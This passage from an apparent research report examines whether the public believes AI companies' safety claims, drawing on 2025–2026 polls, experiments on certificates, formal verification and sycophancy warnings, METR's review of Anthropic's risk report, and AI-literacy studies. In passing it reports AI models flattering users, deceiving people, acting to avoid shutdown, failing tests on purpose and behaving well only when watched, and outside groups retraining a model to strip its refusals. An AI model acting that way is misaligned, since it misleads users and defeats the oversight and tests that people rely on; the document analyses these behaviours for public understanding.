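Field came closest to the experiment we need, but his participants were AI experts. He randomly assigned each person one of four passages and measured their beliefs before and after they read it. One passage was by Russell, and another, included for comparison, was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Field didn't test whether a warning affects people who see AI as a tool differently from people who see it as an agent, and his sample was too small to show this.

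For the public, researchers would first measure how people picture AI, several weeks before the experiment. They would then randomly give each person either an argument or a harmless text such as the one about music, and ask about the danger before and after. The analysis would estimate

change in concern = *a* + *bM* + *cA* + *d*(*M* × *A*) + error,

where *M* is 1 for people with the programmed-rules view and 0 for everyone else, and *A* is 1 for people who read the argument and 0 for those who read the harmless text. The argument's effect is *c* on people without the view and *c* + *d* on people with it. The number that matters is *d*, which statisticians call the interaction.

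The researchers would run this for at least two arguments. If the programmed-rules view makes it harder to accept that an AI could have goals of its own, *d* should be negative for the argument about competent agents and close to zero for the argument about catastrophic tools. If *d* is equally negative for both, people with that view may just be harder to persuade in general.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose an argument raises concern by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, but by only half as much among the third of people with the programmed-rules view. If changes in concern have a standard deviation of one point, a study of about 400 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.28-point increase. Detecting the difference between the groups would take about 7,200 people for each argument, and more if the questions about AI measure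 people's views poorly. Testing two arguments would take more people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across all three of their experiments, but would still be feasible.

Even then, people with different pictures of AI would also differ in education, age and politics, and any of these could produce the interaction. The researchers could deal with this by first teaching a random half of the participants how developers train a model, and checking that the lesson changed how they pictured AI. If *d* comes from the programmed-rules view, people who give up that view should respond to the argument about competent agents more like everyone else.

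Finally, the study could test whether people accept arguments for good reasons by presenting each argument in a sound version and a version with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. If people with the mind view find both versions of the argument about agents equally worrying, their picture of AI is making them more receptive to the conclusion without helping them judge the reasoning.

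## Do people believe AI companies when they say their systems are safe?

Most Americans say they don't trust the people who run AI companies, but pollsters rarely ask whether they believe a particular assurance. In a test of assurances about a hypothetical AI financial adviser, neither a certificate nor a mathematical proof made people trust the AI more. Apparently nobody has compared how people with different views of AI respond to an assurance, so the link between their views and their responses is an inference.

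### What the polls asked in 2026

Pew Research Center asked Americans its question in February and published the answers in June. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out eight days later. In December, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) added a figure from a new Pew survey.

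| Month | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence | Pew Research Center |
| September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they hadn't | Lange |
| September | Leaders of AI companies | 29% had "not so much" trust and 45% had none | Quinnipiac University |
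| November | Leaders of technology companies | 33% had confidence, less than for the other groups in the survey | Ludwig |

These figures don't form a trend, because each question covers a different group. The February question includes a bank that uses AI to screen loans as well as the firm that built the model, and the November one includes people who run social networks or sell phones. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but that question covers far more than AI developers. Gallup (2026), which ran that survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults.

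When the February question was asked in 2024, 59% also lacked confidence in companies. Since then, the share has fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats. It seems unlikely that the two parties' supporters changed their ideas about how AI works in opposite directions, so politics is a better guess at the cause.

Distrust is also common in Britain. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

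Many Americans think AI companies have both good and bad motives. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought these companies were trying to give themselves more power and 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have thought both.

### Distrusting a company and disbelieving a claim

A person can distrust a company and still believe something it says. Airline passengers rarely admire the executives, but they board the plane because inspectors check it and crashes are rare. Someone might also trust a laboratory's staff to be honest but doubt that their tests would catch a model that behaves well only when people are watching.

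Questions about trust in leaders mainly concern the company's honesty, not whether its tests could have found a problem. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is a broad question from 13 November about the leaders of major AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) is a little more specific, with separate items on whether companies are upfront about their products' risks, whether they sincerely want to limit harm, and whether their leaders are credible.

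YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), a British question from 25 September, comes closest to a specific claim. It covers confidence in companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. These are separate abilities, since a model could do exactly what its user intends even if the user is a thief. Somebody who answers "not much" may be worried about criminals and have no opinion about misaligned AI.

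In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. If a company proved that its model had no harmful goals of its own, the larger group could believe it and still worry about people misusing the model.

In a September CNN poll, three-quarters of Americans said the rapid growth of AI left them more fearful than hopeful, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026). Their fear doesn't show whether they believe companies' safety claims, since a frightened person might be suspicious of an assurance or glad to hear one.

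### A certificate, a proof and €100,000

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of assurance on 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 (the abstract mistakenly says €10,000) and could give any part of it to an online bank's adviser to invest. Some got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Others learned that TÜV, a German agency known for checking cars, had certified the AI's processes, or that a mathematical proof had verified its results. The rest got a certified human adviser.

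Mathematical proof, or formal verification, is in principle a much stronger check than testing. Testers try a limited number of cases, while a proof covers all of them. For an AI adviser, the proof might establish that

for every client *x*: if *x* is averse to risk, then *f*(*x*) is a low-risk portfolio,

where *f*(*x*) is what the AI recommends to that client. If the rule fails for any possible client, the checking software can produce an example.

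| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither assurance raised trust in the AI. The paper's title asks whether verification is nevertheless "decisive for investment behavior", and the figures don't show that it is. People with the verified AI invested about €4,300 more on average than people with the unassured one, but the sums varied so much within each group that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The median was €15,000 higher, but people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people choosing differently could change it a lot.

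The only clear effect was that people felt they understood the adviser better, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". This is direct evidence that an assurance can make people more confident in their mental model of an AI. The study didn't record what that model was, and its materials explained verification only briefly, so people may have felt better informed than they were.

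People who felt they understood their adviser also tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.35. But the verified AI scored 0.12 points lower on trust than the unassured one. If the feeling of understanding had caused that trust, it should have scored about 0.15 points higher. Cadario's diagrams made people feel they understood a skin cancer algorithm and also made them more willing to use it. The diagrams at least described how the algorithm worked, whereas people shown a certificate are told only that somebody has checked the system.

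Participants may have been right not to trust the verified AI more. A proof that cautious clients get cautious portfolios doesn't show that the investments will do well. The researchers also told people what each assurance didn't cover. For example, those with the certified AI read that certification didn't ensure FinBot worked correctly. A company advertising its AI might be less frank and more persuasive. And nobody could lose real money, which may have made the adviser's quality seem unimportant.

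News about the investments had a much larger effect. The researchers told half the participants that their money had grown by 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had shrunk by 3% a year. The first group rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and the second group rated it at 3.42, although both had read that market conditions were partly responsible.

If people judge AI companies by their track records, a year without an accident will reassure them more than a safety report does. But a clean record is a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe, because a system with a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one.

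### Labels on AI products

Studies of simpler labels have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 research by Scharowski and colleagues in which labels increased users' trust in AI, and a 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which they did not. According to Tausch and colleagues, people in the 2024 study considered a seal for mathematical verification more important than seals for transparency or training data, but seeing the seal didn't make them trust an AI more. So although large majorities tell pollsters that they want independent safety standards, a certificate may not reassure them.

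One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point". A label may help a system that people trust moderately but add little once they trust it enough. Fischer and colleagues describe the effect as fading when trust is very low or very high. If that is right and also applies to companies, labels would have the least effect on the 45% of Americans who have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies.

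People can also misread a label. A seal called WebTrust vouched for the business and security practices of early online shops. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, which found that the seal raised customers' expectations of the products instead. A seal certifying that an AI company follows a recognised testing procedure could similarly mislead people into thinking its model is safe, since a company can follow the procedure perfectly and find that the model is dangerous.

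### Warnings about flattery

Warning labels make the opposite kind of claim, and researchers have tested one for an alignment problem called sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to flatter its users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

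Some people saw no label. Others saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The longest banner added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each warning's effect in standard deviations, compared with no label. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is considered small.

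| Measure | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling of being in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The paper concludes that warnings change perceptions of the AI without reliably reducing its influence, because the first three rows are statistically significant and the last two aren't. The contrast is weaker than that suggests, since the effect on feeling in the right is almost as large as the effect on how objective the chatbot seemed. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a result as evidence of no meaningful benefit only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results in the last two rows, only the longer warning's effect on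 making amends met that standard. The study does establish that a true warning, visible throughout the conversation, had little effect on anything it measured.

The people who saw the warning had good reason to discount the chatbot's praise, but they discounted it only slightly and felt about as justified as everyone else. One explanation in the paper is that people accept a general warning but don't think it applies to them. Another is that the chatbot made them feel understood despite the labels.

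Distrust of companies may work similarly. According to Pew Research Center, 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, and some of them might tell a pollster that they have no trust in AI companies. People can act on an assurance that they would say they don't believe. This is an inference, because nobody in the sycophancy study judged a company's statement.

### Who gives the assurance

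How far an assurance should change a listener's mind depends on whether the speaker would have given it anyway. In terms of probability,

odds of safety afterwards = odds before × *P*(assurance | safe) / *P*(assurance | unsafe).

Suppose a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the model is safe should be about 54% confident after hearing the company's assurance. If an outside tester would approve 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, the same listener should be 75% confident after the tester approves the model. These numbers are invented, but they show why distrusting a company is a reason to ignore its assurance, not to believe the opposite. Independence isn't enough either, because a tester with poor tests or little access might approve unsafe models as often as the company does.

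Most Americans support outside checks on AI. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their test results.

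People who work with AI also care who does the checking. Fischer and colleagues showed labels to 16 practitioners, mostly engineers and software developers, who said their trust depended heavily on the issuer's credibility. The practitioners disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. One said the label looked like something on a washing machine and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

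Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, a question polls rarely ask. 30% picked the government and 14% picked Anthropic, while the other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The choices didn't include an independent tester, which more people might have chosen than either.

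People who prefer the government to a company don't necessarily trust the government. In February, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half trust information from government agencies. Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2026, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the share without confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. An official safety certificate might therefore reassure one party's supporters more than the other's, and which party that is could change after an election.

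### When the warning comes from inside

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Lange reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, gave the same warning and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%.

A warning like this seems more credible than a company's assurance because the speaker has something to lose by giving it. Social psychologists have long known that people can be persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power than when he argued for giving them less. Apparently nobody has run a similar experiment with AI researchers. The nearest evidence comes from Engagious's focus groups, where liberals found technology executives'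 warnings fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

The public may not agree that these warnings go against the company's interest. A warning that AI could end humanity also implies that the company makes very powerful technology, and it can help justify rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. People who suspect this motive can dismiss both a company's assurances and its warnings as self-serving.

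An employee who resigns gives up a salary, so their warning is harder to dismiss as marketing. But a single resignation is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving with a public warning in a given year even if the danger is low. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

We should expect at least one warning from an employee in most years, and three in an average year, whether or not the company is dangerous. A dozen in one year would be stronger evidence of danger. The silence of other employees isn't strong evidence of safety, since they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

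What the insider claims also matters. An employee is well placed to know that a model failed a test or that managers ignored the result. They have less of an advantage in predicting whether humanity will survive the next ten years, because that also depends on governments, competitors and future inventions.

### One review and four readers

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence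 suggested. A newspaper could accurately report either that outside experts agreed with Anthropic or that they found its report inadequate.

The reason for METR's agreement matters as much as the agreement. Roughly,

risk = *P*(the model attempts serious harm) × *P*(it succeeds if it tries).

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of attempting harm and a 0.1% chance of succeeding if it tries, while another has a 0.1% chance of attempting harm and a 10% chance of succeeding. Both pose a risk of one in 10,000. If later versions of both could succeed half the time, the first would pose a risk of 5% and the second a risk of one in 2,000. An assurance that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited therefore has to be reassessed whenever those capabilities grow.

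How readers interpret the review could depend on how they picture AI. Nobody appears to have tested the interpretations below, which are based on reasoning alone.

Training can give a new model abilities that nobody specified, but someone with the programmed-rules view might take "limited capabilities" to mean that nobody has written the dangerous features yet. They would expect the risk to stay low until a programmer adds one, which a responsible company could promise not to do. They might also be too alarmed by METR's doubts about safeguards if they think safeguards are the rules that control everything the model does.

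Someone with the lookup view would probably find the review reassuring and a little strange, since a database has no aims that could be misaligned. They would be thinking about what a model might tell people, and would miss the danger of what it might do with access to other software, as in the Hugging Face incident.

Picturing AI as a mind could leave a reader either alarmed or reassured. A reader who imagines an agent with its own plans may conclude that the AI wants to hurt us but is still too weak to do it. METR couldn't rule out harmful aims, but it didn't find any. A reader who imagines a considerate helper may conclude that independent experts have vouched for the AI's character, which METR declined to do.

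Capabilities are easier to test than aims, although a model might fail a test on purpose. Someone with the black-box view might notice only that the evidence couldn't rule out misalignment, and too hastily decide that the whole review is guesswork.

METR's review is good evidence that Anthropic's models of July 2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence that those models were aligned, and hardly any evidence that a more capable successor would be safe.

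## Does knowing how AI works help people judge safety claims?

It may, but apparently nobody has tested this. Researchers have linked knowledge of AI to how willing people are to use it and how dangerous they think it is, but neither shows whether they judge safety claims well. Good judges accept sound claims and reject unsound ones, so knowledge helps only if it increases

*D* = *P*(accept | the claim is sound) − *P*(accept | the claim is unsound).

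Suppose people accept 80% of sound assurances and 60% of unsound ones. If a course on AI makes them more suspicious and those rates fall to 50% and 30%, *D* is still 20 points, so their judgement hasn't improved. For the same reason, the newcomers' larger shifts at the Harvard event don't show how well they judged the arguments.

### Does more information help?

Many scientists and teachers assume that people reject expert claims because they don't know enough, and that more education would fix this. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. It has some appeal for AI, because someone who learns that developers train a model rather than write its rules has one less bad reason to dismiss warnings about misalignment.

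The best-known objection comes from the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who tested the deficit model on climate change in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012). Americans with the best grasp of science and numbers were the most divided along cultural lines. If ignorance explained why some Americans weren't worried, this group should have worried most. Overall, knowledge was hardly related to concern. Less concerned people answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly on average, and more concerned people 12.3, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*.

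Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so people have good reason to believe what their group believes. People who reason well are also better at defending that belief. The study was correlational, though, and it measured general scientific ability, not whether people knew how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

Other researchers have found that explaining the mechanism does help. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Ranney and Dav Clark gave Americans a short account of how greenhouse gases trap heat, and both conservatives and liberals became more accepting of climate change. Kahan also says, in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), that information can help as long as accepting it doesn't feel like betraying one's group.

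That condition may be easier to meet for AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties' supporters differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. But people have loyalties besides party, and an engineer whose friends all work for AI companies may be as reluctant to accept a warning about AI as a campaigner is to accept an assurance that it is safe.

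Studies of AI itself give mixed results. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) cites one study in which people with more technological competence trusted AI more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier. For the paper's own survey, 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good or bad. Because of this difference in weighting, teaching the public what the experts know might not close the gap between the two groups.

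### Less knowledge, more use

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

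The table covers the first six studies. Its correlations come from the published test statistics, using *r* = *t*/√(*t*² + degrees of freedom).

| Study | Who took part | What counted as willingness | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Favourable views of AI products and companies | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 students | Using AI for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Having used AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
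| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Favourable views of AI products and companies | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Suppose an AI predicts which jokes an audience will find funny. This is more astonishing to someone who thinks it takes a sense of humour than to someone who knows that the machine matches patterns. In Study 4, people with low scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Statistically, this difference in agreement accounted for between about a tenth and a third of the link between knowledge and willingness.

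Study 7 supports the explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 1,006 people either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or tasks that don't, such as checking facts. People who knew less about AI were more willing to give it the first kind of task, while people who knew more were more willing to give it the second. The researchers also tried to change the sense of magic directly by describing AI-generated music to 1,032 people as either enchanting or efficient. This test was inconclusive, because the description did not significantly change the link between knowledge and willingness.

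Being willing to use AI is also different from believing it is safe. In Study 5, people who knew less about AI thought it less capable and were more afraid of it, on a scale that included the fear that it will turn against humans, yet they were slightly more willing to use it. Only one question in the series comes close to measuring trust in an assurance. In Study 1, people in countries with fewer AI skills were more likely to say they trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. This correlation between countries may not hold for individuals, and adjusting for the countries' level of development weakened the study's overall link by about 40%.

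*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed Study 3, which had averaged people's use of five kinds of tool. The link was strong for image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps, with 32% lower odds of having used such a tool for each additional standard deviation of knowledge. It was much weaker for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis adjusted for. Study 3 is therefore poor evidence about chatbots. The reanalysis doesn't affect the other six studies, which used different measures.

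Scores on the knowledge tests probably reflect how familiar someone is with computing more than whether they could evaluate a safety report. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the 17 questions in the test for Studies 3, 5 and 7. One question is about how people program AI systems, and the scoring counts "by computer code" as correct and "using data" as wrong. Someone who knows how language models learn might therefore lose a point that someone who thinks AI follows programmed rules would get. The 25-question test for Studies 2, 4 and 6 includes questions about health privacy law and payment card standards.

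The kind of knowledge people have about AI seems to matter. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood AI ethics better found uses of AI less acceptable, while general AI skills made no clear difference to how acceptable people found personal uses. The experts in Field's survey knew about machine learning, but 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's warning about the off switch.

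### A test that counts some worries as knowledge

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, published a survey that seems to show knowledge makes people more cautious. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults and scored them on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The table comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

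| | High score (12–16) | Moderate score (8–11) | Low score (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Expert-level AI should never be developed, or only once it is proven safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |

When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, low scorers most often chose the technology companies developing it, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. This is a correlation, and although people who want companies to decide are probably more likely to believe their safety claims, the survey answer doesn't measure that belief.

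People who called themselves advanced or expert had views fairly similar to those of low scorers. 46% of them supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers and 52% of people who work in AI. Some of them may overestimate what they know, and people who work in AI may be optimistic about their own industry.

Another possible explanation is careless answering. Someone who clicks at random gets a low score and also seems to hold weaker opinions in every direction. Low scorers did see less danger and less benefit in AI. They were also less educated, with 78% having no college degree, compared with just under half of high scorers.

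The scoring creates part of the link between knowledge and worry. The test marked as correct the statements that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to avoid being shut down. Both were defensible by then, because models had done these things in safety tests. But anyone who believes them has already accepted much of the case for danger. Someone who gets ten of the other questions right has a high score if they also get these two right, and a moderate score if they don't. The test also marked as correct the statement that AI can't feel genuine emotions, so a respondent with a perfect score believed that AI can resist shutdown without feeling anything. Recalculating the scores without the questions on deception and shutdown would show how much of the link remains.

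The institute also had an interest in the result. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the institute organised the celebrity statement calling for the ban and released the poll alongside it. Before answering, participants read that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. This may have made everyone more worried, but it is less likely to explain the differences between high and low scorers, who read the same text.

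### Which mistakes matter for safety

*Six misconceptions about large language models* lists these mistakes: that models are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they only memorise, that they remember either everything or nothing about a user, that safety training is a removable filter, and that they either think like people or understand nothing. The mistake about remembering users matters more for privacy than for alignment, but several of the others could lead someone to misjudge a safety claim.

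The belief that AI only predicts words is roughly true of the model, but it can mislead people as much as the belief that AI has a mind. GeneGPT, a language model that researchers connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A safety test of a model by itself may therefore reveal little about the same model with access to a company's email and bank account. People who think of AI as a word predictor may not ask whether the company tested the model with its tools, and neither may people who think it has a mind, because they expect an honest character to stay honest whatever tools it has. The word-predictor mistake may be harder to correct, because people who make it can point out that they are right about how the model works.

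A system called FunSearch found new mathematical constructions by having a language model propose many candidates and a separate program check them. The same method could produce new kinds of cyberattacks, because a hacker can easily check whether an attack has succeeded. People who think AI only produces an average could dismiss warnings about such attacks.

The filter mistake matters most when a company lets people download its model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids some political topics partly because of its training and partly because of filters in the company's app. Outside groups retrained the published model to remove many of the refusals while keeping most of its reasoning ability. A company's assurance that its model refuses dangerous requests may therefore be true of its own app but not of a copy on someone else's computer.

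This list of mistakes comes from a conceptual analysis, and its author didn't test whether correcting them improves judgement. The closest evidence is Chen's experiment, in which a video about how language models work made people more willing to reject explanations that contradicted themselves, but no more willing to reject wrong explanations that were consistent.

### Choosing between experts

However much laypeople learn, they will usually have to rely on experts, and the experts disagree. For example, a company's safety team might say that a new model is safe to release while an outside researcher says that it isn't. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their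 track records.

A novice who can't check the arguments may still notice which side answers the other's objections and which changes the subject. This is weak evidence, because a good debater can be wrong. In a dispute between an AI company and a researcher, the company may also have test results that the researcher has never seen. The researcher could then lose the argument for lack of access to those results, and the audience might not notice what the company had left out.

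Agreement among experts is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call a model safe when it is safe as when it isn't. A novice who starts out undecided should be about 67% confident after hearing one such expert call the model safe, and 89% confident after hearing three who each examined it. If the second and third only repeat the first, the novice should stay at 67%. Goldman concludes that mere followers add no evidence, but Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that they sometimes do. For instance, a follower who can't check the tests might still be good at choosing whom to follow, in which case their agreement is some evidence.

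Expert opinion also depends on who counts as an expert. Field asked people whether the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry averaged 3.57. Both groups were small, but some difference is likely because people who think the danger is serious are more likely to go into safety research.

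There is no credential for judging whether an AI is safe that is equivalent to a surgeon's licence, which shows that other surgeons have examined the holder's skills. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and study models, but Field's results suggest that many people with one have never looked closely at the arguments about catastrophic risk.

Non-experts can easily spot when an expert has an interest in a claim, but it is hard to use this to decide whom to trust, because so many experts have one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center said that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of American adults, and pointed out that the experts work in the field they are judging. Campaigners and safety researchers also have interests, since their funding and reputations may depend on the danger being real. A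 novice who ignored everyone with an interest would have almost nobody left to ask, and would exclude most of the people who have seen the tests. It is more useful to look for claims that go against the speaker's interest, or that an outsider with full access has confirmed.

Track records are often the best evidence for a novice. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction this way, but experts also make smaller predictions. If a company writes before release that its model won't hide mistakes from users, and a sceptic writes that it will, anyone can later see who was right. Being right about small failures doesn't prove an expert is right about catastrophes, but it is better evidence than confidence or fame.

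Some philosophers object that using these kinds of evidence well also takes expertise. A novice may not know which experts are independent, or which predictions were hard to make. This is a good reason for institutions to publish who paid for a test, what access the testers had and how their earlier predictions turned out.

### What an adequate mental model needs

Norman thought that a user's mental model doesn't have to be complete as long as it works. Laypeople can judge safety claims without knowing the mathematics of neural networks, but they do need to know a few facts that change what they would ask.

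| What to know | What to ask about a safety claim |
|---|---|
| Training shapes a model's behaviour, and a model may not follow its instructions | Did the company test the behaviour, or only forbid it? |
| A model is one part of a product | Did the test include the tools and access that the product has? |
| A model can behave differently in new situations, or when it detects a test | How closely did the tests resemble real use, and could the model tell them apart? |
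| A system can pursue a goal without having feelings | What does it do when something blocks its goal? |
| Researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a model | Does the claim concern behaviour that people can measure, or hidden aims? |
| Companies update models, and other people can modify published ones | Which version does the claim cover? |

These facts correct the main errors of the four views without requiring anyone to decide whether AI is conscious. The choice of facts is a judgement, and nobody has shown that people who learn them have a higher *D*. People also can't work out whom to trust from these facts, so they would still need Goldman's kinds of evidence.

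Suppose a company announces that its chatbot passed all 500 tests for deception. If the tests were a fair sample of ordinary conversations, we can be 95% confident that the chatbot deceives users in less than about 0.6% of conversations, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With a million conversations a day, that still allows for almost 6,000 deceptions. If the chatbot could detect that it was being tested, the calculation doesn't apply.
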